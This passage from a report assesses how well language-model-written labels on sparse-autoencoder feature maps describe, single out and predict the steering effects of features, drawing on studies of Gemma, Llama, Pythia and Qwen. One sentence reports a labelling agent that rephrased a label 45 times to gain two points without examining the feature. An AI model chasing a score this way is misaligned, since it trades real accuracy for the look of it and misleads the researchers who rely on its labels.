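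Testing against close negatives alone would be too harsh. "Cooking" is a poor label for someone looking for the olive oil feature, but it is good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of what a region of the map contains. Publishing two scores, one against random texts and one against close negatives, would serve both users. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the researchers chose their negatives in the same way, and a single percentage next to a map label doesn't show how they were chosen.

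### Writing texts from the label

Another way to expose a label that is too broad is to have a language model write new texts from it and check whether the feature fires on them. For example, if a feature labeled "cooking" fires only on mentions of olive oil, and the model writes ten texts about cooking of which two mention olive oil, the label's generative accuracy is 20%.

Two systems from 2026 use this kind of feedback to improve labels. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language-model agent propose several labels for a feature, design experiments to test them, and revise them based on the activations it observes. They report that the resulting labels have significantly higher generative and predictive accuracy than those from existing methods.

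In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write labels directly from a feature's vector. They first train it on Neuronpedia's labels, then have it propose several labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts from each proposal, and the proposal's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. They train the labeller to prefer high-scoring proposals to lower-scoring ones, and repeat the process. These are the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The input score measures how well a label captures the inputs that activate the feature.

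| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy (first layer, second layer) | Input score (first layer, second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, GPT-4o-mini | 21.0%, 27.8% | 62.7%, 70.3% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0%, 49.4% | 71.3%, 86.3% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 38.9%, 49.3% | 77.0%, 86.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1%, 54.5% | 77.3%, 84.3% |

SAEExplainer roughly doubles the generative accuracy of the default labels, but GPT-5, a stronger labelling model, achieves most of that gain without special training. SAEExplainer's remaining lead is on a measure very close to the one it was trained to maximise. On the input score, which is more independent of that training, it matches GPT-5 at one layer and is slightly behind at the other.

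In one example of a label that SAEExplainer fixes, Neuronpedia described a feature as responding to coding syntax and elements of web development. A text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label names the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 listed for the feature.

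Generative tests penalise labels that are too broad but not labels that are too narrow. Texts written from the label "bread baking" would all strongly activate feature 5,021, the invented feature that responds to materials setting, so the label would score highly even though it leaves out paint and concrete. To catch labels that are too narrow, a tester needs a detection test that includes texts on which the feature fires weakly.

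### When experts write the labels

If detection scores measure the quality of labels, labels written by careful experts should score well. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in an informal study of Gemma-2-2B, using features from a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 20. They started with labels from Delphi, the open-source software that runs detection and fuzzing, and checked the labels of the first 50 features by hand. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven missed part of what the feature responds to or covered too much, and seven described the input when the feature is better understood by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

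They then compared labels for 27 features from three sources, and the labels from interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer the model, did worst. The other labels came from Delphi and from an agent that could run its own experiments.

| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
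| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84%, which exaggerates the gap. The 58% is the experts' score on the detection test alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three tests. The experts' average over the three tests is 67.6%.

Errors by the judge seem to explain much of what remains. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts', so a careful judge could only do worse with the experts' label by accepting texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the feature. If half the test texts didn't activate the feature, about three quarters of those would have to contain one of these two phrases to explain the drop.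 That is hardly possible unless somebody selected the texts for those phrases, so it is more likely that the judge misapplied the longer label.

The embedding test also suggests that the experts understood the features better than their detection score implies. It uses a text-embedding model instead of a judge to measure whether a label is closer in meaning to the texts on which the feature fires than to the others. The experts score within two points of Delphi. The test is cruder and could be missing real differences, but it should have picked up at least part of a misunderstanding as large as the detection score suggests.

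Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest another explanation, which they call weak evidence: many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, so scores are limited no matter who writes the label. Some of their data fit this explanation. The best label averaged 91.6% when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, and 76.7% when no token accounted for even a tenth. But this limit can't explain why the experts scored so far below two automated methods on the same features.

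The study is small, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated labels and judged all the labels, so it may have favoured its own style. The experts also wrote for human readers rather than for the score, and included edge cases and effects on the output. Conversely, labels written for the score can be poor descriptions of the feature. The agent once rephrased the same label 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature any further.

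Another informal experiment from 2026, on 40 features from layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, had worse results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each feature from the five passages that activated it most strongly, and the test used the next ten. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance, and on an embedding test about 40% of the labels were closer to the non-activating texts than to the activating ones. For one feature, the top three passages were all about the online marketplace Redbubble, while the eighth was about an Indian bandit.

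These results do not show that 40% of labels are misleading. The differences in similarity averaged only around 0.01 to 0.02, and with ten passages per feature, many could fall on either side of zero by chance. Embeddings are also poorly suited to labels about form, because a correct label such as "the suffix -ating" is not close in meaning to text containing the suffix. Labels usually fit strong activations best, so near-chance detection on passages ranked sixth to fifteenth suggests that five examples were too few or that something was wrong with the set-up.

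### The same feature on other texts

A pattern that looks convincing on one set of texts can also disappear on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before anyone was mapping SAE features. They studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, using one vector per sentence from its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date, and in novels they described somebody taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

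To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. Across four collections of text, though, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. That average probably comes from few neurons, because the annotators saw only 25 neuron sets across all four collections.

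Bolukbasi and colleagues also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences chosen with a random direction instead of a neuron. They explain this partly by how BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents anything in the model.

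This problem should affect SAE features less than BERT's neurons, because an SAE learns directions that few texts activate. But a label still describes the texts given to the labelling model, which are mostly in English.

### English, Russian and Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels hold in other languages. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert between them without changing the words. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated text of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected about 4% in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian.

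He ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 features fired on the last token of each. Many of the features respond to meaning. The average overlap (features active in both texts, divided by features active in either) was 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. The overlap between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence was 0.73.

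To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. He looked up their labels on Neuronpedia and kept the features whose labels a language model classed as describing content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than spelling or grammar. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't.

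| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.4 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 4.1 |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The gap was larger in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model Karne tested, where the miss rate at layer 22 was 5.9% for English and 53.8% for Serbian.

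Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound, because a feature had to fire in English and Russian to enter the test but did not have to fire in Serbian. An invented example, which leaves Russian aside, shows how this selection can produce a gap between two languages with the same overall miss rate. Of 100 features, 50 fire on 90% of English sentences about their topic and 30% of Serbian ones, and the other 50 do the reverse, so the overall miss rate is 40% in both languages. Selecting only the features that fire on a particular English sentence leaves about 45 from the first group and 15 from the second. If each firing is independent, these 60 features miss 25% of English paraphrases and 55% of Serbian translations. Selecting on a Serbian sentence instead would reverse these two rates.

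The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem, because Karne used neither of them to select features. The words and their order are also identical in both. At layer 16, the miss rates are nearly the same. At layer 53, the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. This is the study's strongest result, though the difference is much smaller than the fourfold gap. The forms with higher miss rates are also probably rarer in training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for under 0.3%, mostly in the Latin alphabet. Karne says only that his results are consistent with rarity as the explanation.

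However, some misses reflect a poor label rather than a failure of translation. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was clearly present in the missed sentence in only 42%, and at least partly present in 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. In such cases, the label was already a poor guide in English, so there was no reason to expect it to predict when the feature would fire in Serbian. Karne made these judgements alone and could see which alphabet the feature had missed.

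Measuring only at the last token also affects the miss rates. A feature that fired on the Serbian word for "skier" in the middle of a sentence, but not on the last token, would count as a miss. Checking every token would show how many misses are of this kind. It would probably lower the Serbian miss rates, and perhaps the English ones too.

Karne got much the same results when he repeated the analysis without filtering by label, so his results mainly show that features respond unevenly across languages. The labels are flawed because they omit this. A user who monitors a model with a feature labelled "violent content" would not learn from the label, or from a detection test in English, that the feature may work less well in Serbian.

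### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A label may predict perfectly when its feature fires and still describe something trivial. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, a problem that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also raises. One substitute is to run the whole procedure on a model that cannot have learned anything and see whether the scores drop.

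Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
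- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control in which every token gets a new random vector each time it appears, so that the input carries no consistent information

They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from every SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

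In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The test therefore fails only on the largest of these models, which is the closest to the ones people want to map.

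The randomised models probably score well because their features are simple. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires only on "dog". The label "the word 'dog'" is then exactly right, and a judge can apply it without difficulty. The structure of the input survives the random weights. If an input vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with few non-zero entries in z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

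Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial networks that random layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

To find the difference that the scores had missed, they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

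Heap and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a high average score because most of its features respond to single words, which are easy to label whether or not the model has learned anything. If the labels on a map score 85% on average, a user can conclude that they predict firing fairly well on that test, but not that the features reflect anything the model learned to compute. Publishing the same score for a randomised copy of the model, along with the entropy of the features, would help her judge. The results don't show that the labels are wrong, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The results also cover only one family of models and one labelling model, so the overlap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

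A map's user is most at risk of being misled when a simple feature has an abstract-sounding label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that training an SAE to be sparse can favour stable cues that accompany a behaviour over the more varied behaviour itself. A feature labelled "reasoning" might then respond only to words such as "therefore". An ordinary detection test would be unlikely to reveal this, because texts that contain reasoning usually contain those words too. As part of their remedy, they insert the suspected tokens into other text. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list makes the feature fire, the label "reasoning" is wrong.

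## Tests of whether a label identifies one feature and predicts its effect

A label can describe a feature accurately but give users little help in finding it. If ten dots on a map are labeled "plural nouns" and all ten features fire on plural nouns, each label will do well on a detection test, but a user who needs one particular feature has to guess which dot it is. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

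### One label, many features

McCann measured collision in 722 hand-labelled features. Marks and colleagues had published the labels with their work on circuits, the chains of components a model uses to produce an answer. The features come from SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. They have only 235 different labels. Of the 722 features, 82.1% share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

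Those 101 features don't all behave alike, and a map that displays only the labels omits the annotators' notes on how they differ. According to these notes, some of the features are limited to algebra or scientific text, and others predict particular words, such as "are" and "were". Of the 70 features in the collection that have a note, 39 have one with a hedge such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Singling out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. A user who learns the label still has to choose among the n features that share it, which takes another log₂ n bits. The average over all features is

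bits still missing = Σ (n/N) log₂ n, summed over the labels

Suppose four features have the labels "dogs", "dogs", "cats" and "birds". Identifying one of them takes 2 bits. Half the time the label is "dogs", which leaves 1 bit missing, so the labels provide 1.5 bits on average. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and their labels provide 6.65 on average, leaving 2.85 missing. About a third of the missing bits come from the label "plural nouns", which 101 features share (101/722 × log₂ 101, or 0.93). Since 2 to the power 2.85 is 7.2, a user who has read the label is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among about seven equally likely features.

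McCann also reports an average of 3.07 features per label, which understates the problem for a user. That average gives "plural nouns" the same weight as each of the 129 labels that belong to a single feature, but a user who clicks on a random dot is 101 times as likely to land on "plural nouns" as on any one of those 129. The average size of the group a user lands in is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by 722, the number of features. The 15 most common labels, which cover between 8 and 101 features each, contribute 14,588/722, or 20.2. The other 396 features are in groups of at least one, which brings the average to at least 20.7. Much of this is due to "plural nouns", and without that label the same calculation gives a minimum of 7.7.

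### How far the count applies to a map

An ordinary feature map shows one SAE, trained at one place in one model. Many of McCann's collisions are between features at different places, so such a map would not show both features. McCann's counts for individual labels show that some collisions would still appear on a single map.

| Label | Features | Places in the two models | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
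| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 | 9 |

A map of one SAE might therefore have five or six dots labelled "plural nouns", not 101. Features at different places in the model may also be successive versions of the same thing as the model passes it from layer to layer. McCann accepts that such collisions could be harmless and informative about the model.

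The collection is also a poor sample of a dictionary. Marks and colleagues looked for features that a model uses on a few tasks, most of them grammatical, and all 15 of the most common labels concern nouns, verbs, subjects or pronouns. Features chosen because they help a verb agree with a plural subject will often have labels about plurals. A random sample of 722 features from one SAE would probably have far fewer collisions.

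The paper's feature counts don't add up either. It gives 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not the stated total of 722. The discrepancy matters little, because even if the 24 missing features all had unique labels, 79.5% of the total would still share a label.

Most maps use labels written by language models, and it is harder to say how often those collide. McCann expects more collisions, because labelling models see fewer examples than the human annotators did and because a label's detection score doesn't fall when other features share it. But the human labels average only three words, and machine labels are usually longer, so exact duplicates could well be rarer. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found over 150 features across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B whose machine-written labels mention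 coffee, but only three had exactly the same label, "references to coffee".

Users may still be unable to tell features apart when their labels are worded differently. Layer 18 has five of the coffee features, with labels such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". McCann's method would count no collisions among them. It also counts the human labels "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three separate labels. Counting identical labels therefore misses some of the ambiguity, probably more of it when the labels are long.

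### Scoring a label against its neighbours

McCann proposes a test called discrimination scoring, which doesn't depend on wording. Suppose feature A fires on plural nouns in scientific writing and feature B on plural nouns in news reports. The tester picks one text that activates A but not B, and another that activates B but not A. A judge sees A's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate A. With the label "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text and will be right about half the time. With "plural nouns in scientific writing", the judge should nearly always prefer the correct one.

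The tester repeats this for the k features that most often fire on the same texts as A, using m pairs of texts for each. A's discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the correct text the higher probability. With k = 8 and m = 4, there are 32 pairs per feature tested, and McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. Each negative is a text that activates a specific rival feature, whereas the close negatives of Ma and colleagues can be any texts that resemble the activating ones.

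The procedure's formula gives credit only when the correct text gets a strictly higher probability, so a judge that gives both texts 90% would score zero, although McCann intends an uninformative label to score about 0.5. Half credit for ties would fix this. Nested features are harder to handle. If a narrow feature fires only on texts where a broader one also fires, the tester cannot form a pair, because no text activates the narrow feature alone. This kind of nesting is common among SAE features.

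McCann has not run discrimination scoring on any features, so nobody knows how labels on a real map would score. Another proposal, which needs no further calls to a judge, is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 95% for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.9%. However, a labelling model could avoid the penalty by adding a redundant word to the label.

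Ronge and colleagues ran something close to a discrimination test on the five coffee features in layer 18. For each label, they chose ten terms that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for café culture, and recorded how strongly all five features responded to all the terms. After rescaling, the feature with the matching label responded most strongly to its own set of terms in two of five cases, compared with the one expected from guessing. They conclude that the labels are unfit for telling these features apart.

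The terms had no surrounding text, which made them a poor test of at least one feature. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It does not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it does fire on "cup of poison". A test with whole sentences might have separated it from the others, although its label would still have described it badly. The test covered five features and fifty terms, so the result is an example of the problem but weak evidence of how common it is.

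### Labels as predictions about interventions

A label that identifies a single feature still describes only the texts on which that feature fires, but someone steering a model needs to know how changing the feature will affect the output.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) separated these two readings of a label in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, before SAE features were in wide use. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On the first reading, a neuron labelled "years" should activate on mentions of years and nothing else. In a sample of 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the label.

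The other reading is that the neuron carries the concept in the model's computation. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the neuron's value with its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They tested both single neurons and groups, and compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace. Choosing by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for labels about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept worked much better.

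Neurons often have several unrelated meanings, which alone could explain why interventions on them fail. The last comparison is some evidence against this explanation, because groups of neurons with the right effect existed and the labels did not lead to them. But these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which intervening on a single neuron changed the answer. SAE features might do better because they have fewer mixed meanings.

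Better labelling models have so far improved descriptions of a feature's inputs more than descriptions of its effects. He and colleagues also gave each label an output score, which measures how well it reflects the feature's influence on what the model writes. At the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, GPT-5's labels had much higher input scores than GPT-4o-mini's, but their output scores were only 1 and 7 points higher. This makes sense if both models read passages on which the feature fires, because reading those passages more carefully reveals little about what the feature does next. SAEExplainer, which writes labels from the feature's decoder vector, had output scores 8 points above GPT-5's at both layers. This may be because steering adds that same vector to the activations. At one layer of Gemma-2-27B, though, GPT-5's labels scored slightly higher.

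### Steering by the label

Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and reported individual cases. Some features had the effects expected from their labels. When they turned up the "mentions of coffee" feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness made the model give cheerful prompts melancholy endings.

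One of the three features labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff" and had a different effect. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Somebody who used this feature to keep a chatbot off the subject of coffee could therefore also change what it writes about funerals. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength they tried.

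The effect also depended on the strength, and not always predictably. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8.

Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings, not as a representative sample. The cases also lack a control. When a prompt has several likely answers, any small disturbance could cause a switch like the one from baseball to soccer. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show whether the switch depended on the tennis feature.

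Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did include random directions in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They argue that steering a feature once, at one strength, is not enough to confirm its label. One feature in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B had a label about an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the label were accurate, turning the feature up should have preserved or increased the disclaimers. Instead, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher at strength 500, and the disclaimers were gone at 1,000. In Gemma-2-2B, turning down a feature with a similar label replaced the disclaimer with statements about a collective "we".

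The Gemma case is clearer, because only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for further coherent switches and found none. They attribute this to Qwen's text having already deteriorated at the strengths that change its style. Standard checks for repetition and abnormal length missed some of this damage, finding no broken text in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

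Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder and the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three kept the recipes' sentence structure but filled it with placeholder text. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers (about 10%), compared with 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

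The three labels give no sign that the features help a model write a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three moves the activations almost twice as far as suppressing one at the same setting, so strength explains part of the difference from single features. But the random directions changed the overall size and angle of the activations by the same amount and did far less of this kind of damage, so strength cannot be the whole explanation.

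### The AxBench dispute

These are studies of chosen features. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that measures steering on a larger scale. The model answers ordinary instructions while a feature steers it, and a judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept in the label, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

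3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.5. With a "China" feature, a model asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing. It got 2 for concept, but 0 for instruction and therefore 0 overall.

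Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than simple baselines, and much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. This may be because the SAEs' features were hard to interpret. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with better labels steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average score for how well labels predict when features fire and an AxBench score for 100 of its features.

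The two scores were only weakly related. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the SAEs in pairs, was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If ties are ignored, this means the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or negative among the least sparse.

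Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. The correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Across the three models, their selection method's scores are on average about 30% higher than those of the best earlier method. The 52.52% advantage they report is the difference between the two methods' improvements over the unselected features.

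The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature is a better choice than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. Choosing features by their effect on the output more than doubled the steering score, but the quality of an SAE's labels was a weak guide to how well it could be used for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to AxBench more directly by changing how features get their labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature predicts each tag, counting a post as a match if the feature fires on more than a certain share of its tokens. Each feature's label is the tag it predicts well, so no language model writes the label.

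Jørgensen and Hansen's measure heavily penalises features that fire on the wrong posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball". One feature fires on 60 of them and 5 other posts, and another fires on 95 of them and 100 other posts. The usual F1 score, which balances missed posts against false matches, is 0.73 for the narrower feature and 0.64 for the broader one. For a tag this common, their setting counts each false match about ten times as much as F1 does, and the scores become 0.57 and 0.16. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with almost no measured effect on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

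They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at two layers, choosing the best strength for each feature separately, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. For several forums, the steering score was about as high as that of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning and one of the stronger baselines in AxBench. They had not used one of the two layers when tuning the method, which makes the result more convincing. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

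The result is good evidence that some SAE features cause what their labels describe. On the concept rating alone, steering with these features scored nearly as well as prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so features that closely track a topic in text often also make the model write about it. Prompting still had the best overall score, partly because steering does some damage to the answer, which Jørgensen and Hansen call "controlled damage".

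The concept ratings may even be too low. The judge gave 0 to an answer in which a "cavalry" feature had introduced a horse. It also gave 0 when a "spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish. That case is less clear, because a user who wanted the model to mention Spain would have been disappointed.

The main limitation for a map is that the method selects few features. Fifty pairs from each of eleven forums gives at most 550 features per layer, or about 0.4% of a dictionary with 131,000 features. Some of the gain also came from the choice of features rather than the new labels, because the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The finding is therefore compatible with AxBench's poor result for features in general, which are what a map displays.

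Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope, the collection of SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used with the base version of the same model. Some of the failures with coffee and tennis could therefore be specific to those SAEs. The success on Gemma could also be the exception, and two model families are too few to tell.

### Choosing a feature from a named cluster

Suppose a user who wants a model to stop discussing baking opens the cluster "Food and cooking" on a map. She finds several similar labels, including "bread baking" for a hypothetical feature 5,021. The AxBench results are only partly relevant to her, because the benchmark tests whether a feature can add a topic to an answer, and she wants to remove one. Suppressing one feature may achieve little if others with similar labels stay active.

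Suppressing the whole cluster, as Team Steer proposed, has the opposite risk. Features in a cluster of decoder vectors point in similar directions, so their effects add up. If m features of length one have an average cosine similarity of c with each other, subtracting all of them at the same strength moves the activations

√(m + m(m − 1)c)

times as far as subtracting one. For eleven features with an average similarity of 0.4, that is 7.4 times as far. For eleven perpendicular features, it would be 3.3 times. A strength that is safe for one feature could wreck the output when she applies it to a cluster. Setting the features' activation values to zero is gentler, because it removes only what is there.

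*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that individual features in crowded parts of decoder space change the model's behaviour at much lower steering strengths than isolated ones. A feature from a dense cluster therefore needs a lower starting strength than one from the edge of the map.

A user who wants a model to talk less about baking would do best to treat the labels as a shortlist. She could take ten features with promising labels, suppress each at several strengths, and keep the ones whose suppression reduces talk of baking more than suppressing a random direction of the same length does. This takes more work than reading labels, but it is manageable with ten features and a few dozen prompts.

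The prompts also need to cover subjects other than baking. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses two measures of how clean an intervention is: whether its effect has the same direction in different contexts, and how much it changes other features. If she tests only on prompts about bread and cakes, neither measure is likely to show that suppressing feature 5,021 spoils advice on paint.

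## Studies of how people use and trust labels and maps

Most of the time, users will read a feature's label and little else. A user who suppresses ten features at several strengths, and compares each with a random direction, hardly needs to trust their labels, but few people will do this for every dot they click on.

### What would show over-trust

To show that people over-trust labels, researchers have to give them a mix of right and wrong labels, know which are wrong, and record what people decide. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studies language models' answers rather than feature labels, but its measure of false trust would be easy to apply to labels. The measure is the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct.

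Suppose a map has 100 labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three users decide which ones to rely on.

| User | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | False trust | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Accepts half at random | 40 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Reads some activating text first | 72 | 4 | 5% | 88 |

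The user who accepts half the labels at random is much more sceptical than the one who accepts them all, but her false trust is the same, and she rejects 40 good labels. False trust also depends on the share of labels that are wrong. If only 5 of the 100 labels were wrong, the user who accepts everything would have a false trust of 5% without having changed her behaviour. A study of over-trust should therefore report separately how many wrong labels and how many right labels people accept.

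Ratings of satisfaction or ease of use are no substitute for testing whether labels mislead users. People may rate a tool highly because it is pleasant to use, because it led them to the right features, or because its wrong labels were convincing.

### ConceptViz

ConceptViz, a tool built by Li and colleagues, is the best-documented case of people working with a labelled feature map. A user types in a concept, such as "superhero", and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording. The tool compares the query with the label of every feature in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest in meaning. For each of these three sets, it ranks the layers by how many of the labels they contain, then averages each layer's three ranks. The user picks a layer and gets a map of its features, with the matching ones highlighted and a red pin marking the query.

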